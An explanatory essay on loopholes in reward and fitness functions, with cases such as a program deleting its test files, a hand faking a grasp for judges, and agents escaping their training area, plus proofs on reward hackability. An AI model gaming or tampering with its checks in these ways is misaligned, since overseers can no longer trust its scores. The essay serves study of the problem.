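# Loopholes in Underspecified Reward and Fitness Functions: Evolution, Reinforcement Learning and Language Models

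## How evolution, reinforcement learning and language models are steered by a score

Computer scientist Peter Krčah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump. In one set of experiments, he scored each creature by how high the block that started lowest in its body rose above the ground. Some high scorers were long, thin poles with a heavy head that fell over instead of jumping, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes these experiments.

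The simulator measured the distance correctly, but Krčah's score left out a condition he took for granted, that the creature should get its foot off the ground by jumping. An optimizer is a procedure that searches for whatever scores well under some rule, called its objective. The intended goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anybody wrote it down. An objective is underspecified when it leaves out conditions that the intended goal contains. A loophole is a way to get a high, correctly computed score on such an objective without meeting the intended goal.

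Researchers have reported loopholes in evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, and language models trained or run against a score. These optimizers work very differently, so we need to know how each one uses its score before we can judge whether a single mechanism explains all the reports.

### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm works much like animal breeding. The programmer starts with a population of candidate solutions, each encoded as a genome, such as a list of numbers, a body plan or the text of a program. The computer runs and scores every candidate, keeps the high scorers, and replaces most of the others with copies of the survivors. The copies contain small random changes (mutation), and many systems also combine parts of two parents (crossover). The computer then scores the new generation and repeats the cycle.

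In this field, the scoring rule is called the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues illustrate it with a legged robot. An experimenter who wants a stable gait might measure how far each robot walks before it falls, and breed from the controllers that went farthest. The score then measures distance before falling rather than the intended goal, a stable gait.

Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, evolved the bodies of robots together with the neural networks that control them. His method starts from minimal structures and lets them grow, combines networks that have different layouts, and sorts the population into species so that new designs do not have to outperform established ones immediately. These mechanisms determine which variants appear and how long they last, but the goal, such as walking or jumping, has to be defined by the fitness function.

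Some digital evolution experiments have no fitness function. Programs copy themselves and compete for processor time or memory, and whatever copies itself best spreads, much as in nature. Researchers mostly use such systems to study evolution. Engineers, who want a particular result, usually write a fitness function.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a single learner, the agent, improves by trial and error, using what happens during a trial as well as how the trial ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The agent receives the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. One run from start to finish, such as a game or a robot's attempt that ends when it falls over, is an episode.

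The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Learning means changing the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try different ones, including some that look unpromising, to find those that lead to more reward.

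Reward is what arrives at a single step. What the agent learns to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10, so an endless series of small rewards has a finite return and can be worth as much as a single large reward.

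The discount factor, γ, can change which behaviour is best. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a corridor of five cells in which both end cells stop the episode and only one gives a reward, of 1. At γ = 0, only the last move into the rewarding cell has any value, so an agent further away has no basis for choosing between moves. At γ = 1, an agent in the middle can go directly to the reward or take a step back first, and both routes are worth exactly 1, so the return does not favour the shorter one. At γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour about 0.73. Murphy points out that the designer chooses γ as well as the reward function. Both are part of the objective, and a poor choice of either can favour the wrong behaviour.

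The textbook section *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms* treats evolution as one way to solve reinforcement learning problems. An evolutionary method runs each policy in a set several times in the environment, rates its performance, and uses the ratings to improve the set. The objective can be the same as in other reinforcement learning methods, but an evolutionary method typically uses only the total reward from each run, while most reinforcement learning methods estimate how much each step contributed.

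### Language models

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which a program feeds it an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard term for this, autoregressive training. Pretraining is also optimization, but its score measures how well the model's predictions match existing text, not whether an answer is correct or useful to the person who asked.

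*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the concepts of reinforcement learning to language models. The language model is already a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The text so far is the state, each new token is an action, and one complete response is an episode. The reward usually arrives only once, when the response is finished. Because a response has a definite end, rewards don't need to be discounted (γ = 1).

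The score can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The reward model then does the scoring, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as taking the place of the environment. It normally rates whole responses, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), even when the training algorithm later divides the credit among tokens. Alternatively, a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Bista connects this second kind of reward with the recent "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

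The update then follows a familiar pattern. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the training program samples several answers to the same question, scores them all, and raises the probability of the tokens in answers that beat the group's average. Trainers usually subtract a penalty as well, so that the quantity the model learns to raise is

reward − β × (distance from the original model)

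where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how much it counts. The penalty keeps the model near its earlier way of writing and is there to prevent degenerate solutions. It makes no reference to the user's intentions.

A score can also steer a language model after training. A program can request fifty answers and keep the one that scores best, or it can run the model's code, send back the error messages and failed tests, and have the model try again. Both methods search over the model's outputs without changing its weights. A language model can also propose the mutations in an evolutionary search. It rewrites surviving programs, which older systems changed at random, and the fitness function still determines which versions survive.

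### Why designers score a proxy

These procedures all need a numerical score, but most things people want cannot be measured directly. Designers therefore use a proxy, an objective that stands in for the intended goal because it is easier to measure or to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand anecdotes about machine learning, gives the example of a household robot. The owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but the robot's reward function measures visible clutter, which the robot can also reduce by putting things in the wrong cabinet.

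Sometimes the designer could score the real goal, but the system reaches it too rarely to learn from. Murphy describes this problem of sparse reward, where the reward is zero for nearly every state and action. A robot that moves at random may never put one block on top of another, and if every attempt earns zero, the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Evolution stalls for the same reason, since selection cannot choose among candidates with equal scores. The usual remedy is a shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate progress. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Specification gaming* (2020) that shaping rewards make some objectives easier to learn than rewarding only the final outcome.

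In other cases the goal is hard to write down. Krakovna and colleagues consider how to specify that a red toy block should end up on a blue one. Measuring the height of the red block's bottom face is natural but not enough. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A small child understands this task from a gesture, but it is easy to miss one of these requirements when writing it down.

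Conflicting goals are even harder to capture in a score. In one of Bista's examples, drones act as flying base stations for a wireless network. The reward adds up service quality and subtracts energy use, collisions and broken constraints, each multiplied by a weight. The drones use too much energy if the weight on service is too high, and save their batteries but serve people badly if the weight on energy is too high. Even a formula that includes every relevant consideration can be wrong, because hardly anybody has four exact weights in mind and someone has to guess them.

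Human feedback partly gets around this. As Krakovna and colleagues observe, recognizing a good outcome is often easier than defining one. Training a reward model on people's judgments makes use of that difference, but the resulting model is also a proxy.

Social scientists knew about the weakness of proxies long before anyone trained a language model. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily social decisions rely on a quantitative indicator, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Lehman and colleagues mention both laws in passing when they discuss fitness functions. I think most readers will find the comparison apt, but it is limited because people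 who game a target, unlike an evolutionary algorithm, generally know that someone is measuring them.

### What the families share and where they differ

In all three families, the search produces candidate behaviour, a scorer gives it a number, and the search shifts toward behaviour that scores higher. No step compares the behaviour with the intended goal, so the designer's wishes influence the selection only if they are included in the score.

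Language models differ somewhat because they also receive a request in words, and pretraining has given them a fair amount of information about what people usually mean by such requests. A model asked to "fix this bug" therefore has more information about the goal than the number of tests that pass. Whether training on that number preserves or weakens this advantage is an empirical question.

The families also differ in what changes during the search. Evolution can alter anything the programmer puts into the genome, including the shape of a body. Reinforcement learning normally changes the policy but not the body. With a language model, training changes the weights, while search at run time changes only the answer. These differences affect which loopholes a search can find. Krčah's toppling poles were possible because his search could redesign the creature, and an agent with a fixed, short,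 squat body would have needed a different loophole.

How often a system receives a score depends only partly on which of the three families it belongs to. An evolutionary algorithm typically gets one number per trial. A reinforcement learning agent in a video game may receive reward many times a minute, so it can collect a lot without ever finishing the game. A language model in training often gets a single number for an answer of several thousand tokens, which makes it more like Krčah's creatures than the game-playing agent, although some trainers also score intermediate steps.

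The three methods probably differ most in what the system starts with. An evolutionary search usually begins with random or minimal candidates and can find a loophole only by producing it through mutation and crossover. A reinforcement learning agent that starts from random weights must likewise hit on a rewarding sequence of actions before it can learn to repeat it. A language model has been trained on a great deal of code before its first scored answer, including tests and the programs people wrote to pass them.

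## What separates a loophole from a bug, tampering or a fooled judge

Nothing malfunctioned when Krčah's poles toppled over, but in many other cases where a machine scores well in a strange way, something did go wrong, such as an arithmetic error or a judge seeing the scene from a bad angle. Researchers often group all these cases under the names specification gaming or reward hacking, so separating them requires a definition.

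A loophole meets three conditions:

1. The scorer computes the objective exactly as the designer wrote it.
2. Every other component involved, such as the simulator, the game or the sensors, works as its makers designed it.
3. The behaviour that earns the high score does not achieve the intended goal.

A robot arm trained on the block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe met all three conditions. The goal was to put a red block on a blue one, and the arm earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. It learned to flip the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top. The reward function correctly registered the extra height, but the red block was still not on the blue one.

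The second condition suggests a practical test, the documentation test. A behaviour passes if it would still score highly with every component working as documented, as the flipped block would.

Krakovna and colleagues use a broader category, "specification gaming", for any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so a simulator bug is also a misspecification, because the designer wrongly assumed that the simulated physics was sound. In one of their examples, a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They add that a real traffic-routing system could contain software bugs or security holes that its designer never thought about. Both kinds of failure are therefore worth worrying about, but their mechanisms differ, since fixing the simulator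 would stop the walker from sliding, while the toppling poles would score just as well in a perfect simulator.

### Failures that resemble loopholes

Bug exploitation is the easiest to tell apart from a loophole. In 1997 the computer scientist Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected a long search but got almost perfect solutions nearly at once. The evolved controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, so the controllers got a perfect score. With correct arithmetic, they would have scored terribly.

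Tampering with the scorer is harder to separate from a loophole. Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolutionary search for repairs to a faulty program, in which the fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks when there was nothing to compare.

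The documentation test does not separate this from a loophole, because programs often delete files and the test function handled the missing files as written. Identifying tampering also requires asking whether the behaviour changed the scoring process. A toppling pole raises only its own score, but once the files were gone, the score no longer measured any program's output, and programs that had done nothing unusual also got perfect marks.

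Outside a closed simulation, that question can be hard to answer. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that has to satisfy its users. It could give them useful directions, or it could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which changes the preferences it is supposed to serve. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear line between the two.

Sometimes the weak component is a judge. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a person watched pairs of short video clips of an agent and picked the clip that came closer to the goal, and a reward model learned from those choices. One agent controlled a simulated hand that had to grasp an object. It learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the only angle the judges could see.

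A human judge has no documentation to check behaviour against, so the nearest equivalent test is whether the behaviour would still have scored highly if the judge had seen correctly what happened. The hovering hand would not have, which makes it a learned-evaluator error. The reward model may have copied the judgments faithfully, in which case the mistake came from the people who trained it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a reward model can also generalize badly from the feedback it gets. The hand's high score counts as an error because the judges' job was to pick the clip closer to the goal and they got that wrong, even though one could argue that the true objective was "whatever looks like a grasp on screen", which the hand met exactly.

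Learned simulators need the same adjustment. Dharna and colleagues recount how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller for the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting and extinguished fireballs as they formed. The network's only specification was to imitate Doom, so it makes sense to judge the trick against Doom itself, where it does not work.

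### Regularities in the data and wrongly learned goals

An unintended pattern in the training data can produce something much closer to a loophole. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn a new task. They evolved networks whose connections could change during a lifetime, showed each one a series of objects several times, and rewarded or punished it for eating them. They randomized which objects were edible in every generation so that each network would have to learn the answers instead of inheriting them.

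According to Lehman and colleagues, some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could be right every time by eating every other item, without identifying any of them. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

Every component worked here, and the scoring rule was sensible, since it favoured eating food and refusing poison. The gap was in the choice of trials. A different order of trials would have exposed the trick under the same rule, whereas no number of extra runs would have lowered the score of Krčah's poles. Whether this is a loophole depends on whether the objective includes the trials used to compute the score. There is a good case for including them, because the scores on those trials were the search's only information about what the researchers wanted, and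 a test suite for a computer program also consists of particular inputs. If they are included, the alternating food meets all three conditions, because the networks scored highly throughout and never did the learning that the experiment was about.

Goal misgeneralization also starts from a pattern in training, but the failure appears after training. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, define it as a case where a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. Their example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert in the same environment always took the right route, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert just as competently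 and collected negative reward, even though it could observe the reward.

The reward function was correct, and in training the agent did what its designers wanted. When its behaviour went wrong, the score fell, whereas exploiting a loophole would have raised it. Shah and colleagues found something similar in Gopher, a language model. They gave it ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values that it had to ask about. Given an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a pointless question first, such as "What's 6?"

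### Plain incompetence

Some bad behaviour is just a poor solution. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train players for eight Atari games, with the game score as fitness. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, most runs converged on a policy in which the player dives to the bottom, fires left and right, occasionally hits an enemy, and soon dies because it does not respond when its oxygen runs low. This policy is easy to find and scores far better than random play, so the search tends to get stuck there.

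The Seaquest diver doesn't do what anybody wanted, but it doesn't score especially well either. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list of reported cases, also distinguishes hacks from solutions that are merely suboptimal. It calls specification gaming a "somewhat vague category" but includes only behaviours that are clearly hacks.

### Two published classifications

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and sorted them roughly into four groups, two of which concern failures. In "misspecified fitness functions", experimenters asked for something other than what they meant to. In "unintended debugging", the search exploited a software or hardware fault that nobody knew about. This division is close to the documentation test, and Feldt's aircraft belong in the debugging group. But besides true loopholes, the misspecified group includes the deletion of target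 files, which is tampering, and a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon that put all the atoms at one point, which the physicists' model should have ruled out.

Dharna and colleagues, writing eight years later about machine learning more generally, distinguish two categories by where the flaw lies. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent's behaviour is valid under the scoring rules but at odds with their purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has too few constraints, so "glitches, omissions, or unintended interactions" let the agent get round the challenge. Designers usually address a flawed reward by changing what they reward, and a loose environment by fixing bugs or enforcing rules they had left unstated.

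The environment category therefore combines problems that the documentation test separates. It includes both a wall that agents can pass through because of a coding error and a gap where nobody thought to build one, though correcting the code would fix only the first. Dharna and colleagues call their boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints specify a task together.

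### Judging a failure by its repair

Their scheme suggests a second test, the repair test, based on whether the designers had to change the objective or the environment. This test is appealing because repairs are documented, but designers often have more than one repair to choose from.

The clearest example comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about the first attempts to train such agents without shaping rewards. The rewards went up, and the researchers assumed the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run outside the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought for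 them.

The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer step in, so Dharna and colleagues file the case under the environment. They add that the case would have gone under reward functions if the researchers had instead penalized agents whenever the built-in player took over. The same behaviour in the same training run can therefore belong to either category depending on which fix the researchers chose afterwards, which cannot be right for a classification of causes.

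The documentation test at least depends on facts that were already fixed when the agents ran away. If the software's makers designed it to hand over units that left the area, the agents found a loophole, because the reward was correct and they still had not learned to fight. If the handover was an accident of how the training software connected to the game, the agents exploited a bug. Foerster's account doesn't settle which happened, but someone who knows the code could.

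Repairs are a poor guide in other cases too. The researchers dealt with the hovering hand by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. This changed what the judges saw but not how their judgments were turned into reward, yet Dharna and colleagues list the case under flawed rewards. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune reordered the items they presented and did not need to change the scoring rule, yet Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions. The repair test can still help an engineer decide which part to work on next.

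### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of reinforcement learning agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward. The researchers wanted to know whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools, and it did. Hiders built shelters from boxes, seekers used ramps to get in, and hiders then locked the ramps away.

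Some hiders used a simpler strategy: they picked up something to hide behind and ran away for good. Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that in early versions the ground went on forever, and that the hiders ran off behind a wall and always won. Packt Hub, citing OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, reports that hiders ran endlessly with a box "in rare cases", when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. In the published version, an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10, a penalty ten times the size of the reward for a successful step of hiding.

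Baker and colleagues count the escape among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Dharna and colleagues put it in their environment category because the researchers added walls to the environment as well as a penalty to the reward, but they say it could easily have gone in the other category. The documentation test classifies it more firmly as a loophole. The ground and the agents' movement worked as built, and the hiders really were out of sight, but the designers had left out the condition that everybody stays in the playground.

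The same project produced a clear bug. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. The walls were meant to be solid, and a simulator that handled contact properly would have stopped the ramp.

Box surfing is harder to classify. Late in training, after about 380 million games, seekers learned to climb onto a box, grab it, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because an agent's movement action applies a force to its own body whether or not it is standing on the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but the movement action did what its programmers had written, and looks wrong only to someone who expects an agent to need a foothold. This case shows the main weakness of the documentation test. Research code often has no separate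 record of what it should do, so "works as designed" can mean either that the behavior follows the code or that it resembles the real world. It is also doubtful that surfing missed the goal, since Baker and colleagues include it among the six stages of strategy they present as their result.

### Q\*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found two exploits in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player jumps between platforms while enemies chase it. In one, the player collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits near the edge until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off. The enemy follows and dies too, and the cycle repeats.

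The published accounts disagree about a detail that determines whether this was a loophole or a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life, but that killing the enemy brings enough points to earn an extra one. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game fails to count the suicide as a lost life, and call this a known bug. The player found a loophole if the earlier account is right, since the game followed its rules in awarding points for the kill and an extra life for the points, but if the later one is right, the player could repeat the trick only because the game didn't count the lost life. The earlier account is probably safer to rely on, since it comes from the experiment's own report and explains where the next life comes from.

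The other exploit is almost certainly a bug. The player finishes the first level and then jumps about, apparently at random, but the game does not move on to the next level. The platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million within the time limit, against a previous record for learning systems of around 24,000. If the game had advanced to the second level as it should, the player could not have kept collecting these points. The exploit did not work every time, and 22 of the trained player's 30 evaluation runs ended with low scores. Nobody on the team knew why it happened. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reports that Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original arcade game, could not speak for the version the researchers had used, but said that it "certainly doesn't look right".

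### Whether "intended" is only hindsight

All of this depends on an intended goal, and a sceptic can fairly ask where that goal comes from, since designers seldom write it down in full. Perhaps they decide that they wanted something else only after they see a strange result and dislike it, in which case "loophole" would just mean a high score that somebody regrets.

Krakovna and colleagues concede part of this. They place the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to separate undesirable surprises from welcome ones. Whether a behavior is a loophole also depends on the goal it is judged against. They note that someone who uses Atari games to measure how well an algorithm raises a score doesn't care whether it used a loophole. By that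 measure, the suicidal Q\*bert player is a success.

Surprise is a poor guide to that goal. Lehman and colleagues treat it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience and warn that hindsight bias makes other people's surprises look predictable. A loophole is still a loophole if the designer foresaw it, so the definition does not mention surprise.

The definition requires evidence of the goal from before the result, and experimenters often leave some. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune randomized which objects were edible in every generation, which would have been pointless unless they wanted networks that learned about the objects. Krčah first scored his creatures on the height of their centre of gravity, but this produced some tall towers that stood still, so he changed the score to get rid of them. He had therefore already rejected height without jumping when the toppling poles appeared.

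The sceptic has a point where no such evidence exists. Antoine Cully and colleagues used evolution to collect gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could adapt to a broken leg. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of foot-contact times, and assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues, in their collection of such cases, classify this as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. Dharna and colleagues, who include two leaders of that collection, cite the same robot as an example of an exploit. Cully's team had no view of what a good answer would look like because they thought none existed, so the case should not count as evidence about loopholes either way.

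## Why an incomplete objective can have an unintended best solution

Researchers found the elbow-walking robot and the other cases described so far by running a search and looking at the result. But whether a loophole exists depends on the objective, the environment and the behaviours available, not on the search, so theorists can study it without running one.

We can write the intended goal as a second reward function, the true reward, and treat the reward the agent actually receives as a proxy for it. Designers rarely have the true reward in this form. But if we assume it exists, each policy has two returns, one under each reward function, and we can compare how the two returns rank the policies.

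### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some switch from one available policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. With J for expected return, there must be two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. A tie doesn't count as an opposite order, so a proxy can be unhackable even if it gives equal scores to two policies that the designer values differently.

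Suppose a courier robot can spend its shift parked, driving carefully or rushing. The owner wants parcels to arrive intact. Proxy A gives a reward of 1 for every parcel dropped off, whatever its condition, and proxy B gives a fixed reward of 5 when the robot leaves the depot.

| Policy | True return (intact parcels) | Proxy A (parcels dropped off) | Proxy B (leaving the depot) |
|---|---|---|---|
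| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Rushed | 6 | 14 | 5 |

Proxy A is hackable because switching from careful to rushed driving raises it from 10 to 14 while reducing the number of intact parcels from 10 to 6. Proxy B is much cruder, but it is unhackable on these three policies because it scores careful and rushed driving equally and, like the owner, ranks both above parking. Proxy A would also be unhackable if the robot could not rush. Hackability therefore depends on the set of policies as well as the two rewards.

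### Why almost every proxy fails the test

Proxy B is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot drives carefully with 90% probability each shift and otherwise stays parked, it delivers 9 intact parcels on average and scores 4.5 on proxy B. Rushing every shift scores 5 but delivers only 6 intact parcels. Switching from the random policy to rushing therefore raises the proxy score by 0.5 and reduces deliveries by three intact parcels.

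The general reason is that return is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and an action, F(s, a), is the number of times it can expect to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Its return is

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. If we use the visit counts as coordinates, every policy is a point in space and every reward function is a uniform slope across that space. Two slopes that face different ways have contour lines that cross, and between the lines there is always a wedge of directions that lead up one slope and down the other. A set of policies that fills even a small region of the space has room for a step into that wedge. The set of all stochastic policies does fill a region, since its action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction.

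Skalse and colleagues prove that on any such set, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return from it, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, ties included. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem needs both. Doubling every reward produces an equivalent reward, and so does adding a potential-based shaping reward. Neither a trivial nor an equivalent reward helps a designer who has left something out, because an agent can learn nothing from the first and the second omits nothing that affects the ranking.

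It doesn't help to consider only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still fill a small region. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without assuming that return is linear, which extends the result to errors in a learned model of the environment. An agent that plans inside an imperfect simulator can rank policies wrongly even if its reward function is perfect.

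With a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment, the wedge may contain none of the steps between policies. Skalse and colleagues show that finite sets allow an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They prove this by gradually rotating the slope of the true reward until two policies tie, stopping before any pair swaps places. Proxy B has a tie of this kind. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If there are only two policies, for instance, a reward can only rank them correctly, rank them backwards or tie them, so a partial tie is impossible.

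Such a proxy exists, but a designer has to find it without knowing the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable. It gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 to the owner.

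Equal pay for all three rooms can fail too. It is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave details out as long as together they don't matter more than any single detail that stays in.

Even the attic-only proxy has a harmless best solution, because a robot that cleans the whole house gets the same top score as one that cleans only the attic. A proxy is hackable if some change for the worse would raise its score, but its highest-scoring policy may or may not be bad. For the top score to require neglecting the kitchen, cleaning the kitchen would have to leave the attic less clean.

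### When omitted attributes compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, add that competition. Their model makes five assumptions:

- The owner cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The proxy rises with some of these attributes and omits at least one.
- The attributes draw on a shared resource, so that beyond some limit more of one means less of another.
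- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The optimizer keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest achievable value.

They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

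The paper's example is a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. A version with two attributes and invented numbers shows how the theorem works. Suppose revenue and well-being can total at most 4, and an amount x of either one adds 1 − 2^(−x) to the owner's utility, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The proxy measures only revenue.

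| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being (omitted) | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 7 | −3 | −6.01 |

Optimizing revenue helps at first, because the owner starts with none and does best when the two attributes are equal. After that, each additional unit of revenue takes away more in well-being than it adds. If well-being cannot fall below 0, the owner finishes exactly where she started, but if it can fall to −3, she ends up far worse off.

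Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns that second possibility. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimizing the proxy will take the owner below that level if an omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if the set of feasible states above any given utility is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The diminishing returns in the table satisfy this condition.

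The theorem applies regardless of the optimizer, but its result depends on the assumption that attributes compete with one another. Real attributes sometimes improve together, as when a simpler program is both faster and easier to maintain. Exploiting a loophole also doesn't always deplete a resource that the objective leaves out. The robot arm that flipped the red block, for example, used up nothing its designers cared about.

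In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed a version of this result for human workplaces, where people paid by results shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend this to AI systems and allow for an agent that has partly absorbed the designer's goals. Suppose two aspects of quality matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the evaluation and the designer's real goals have equal influence on the agent, it spends 80 per cent of its effort on the measured aspect and 20 per cent on the other, when the best split would be half and half.

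This result follows almost directly from the assumption that an evaluation adds weight only to what it measures. Wang and Huang's second theorem is more informative but rests on a stronger assumption, that a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact in ways that need separate checks. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Unless the resources for evaluation grow as fast as the square of the number of tools, the evaluation covers a smaller share of what can go wrong as tools are added.

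Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two remedies. If the optimizer leaves the omitted attributes untouched, every gain in the proxy is a real gain, but the system in the table could then never leave the first row. Alternatively, the owner can revise the proxy at short intervals, each time rewarding whatever currently adds the most utility for the resources it uses. She should reward revenue until the two attributes are equal, and then stop. This works only if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react.

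### The geometry of Goodhart's law

The owner's utility in the table rises before it falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this pattern also appears in reinforcement learning problems with no explicit shared resource. They again represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. Every point in the solid belongs to some policy that randomizes its actions state by state, so such a policy can match the visit counts, and therefore the return, of the courier's morning coin flip.

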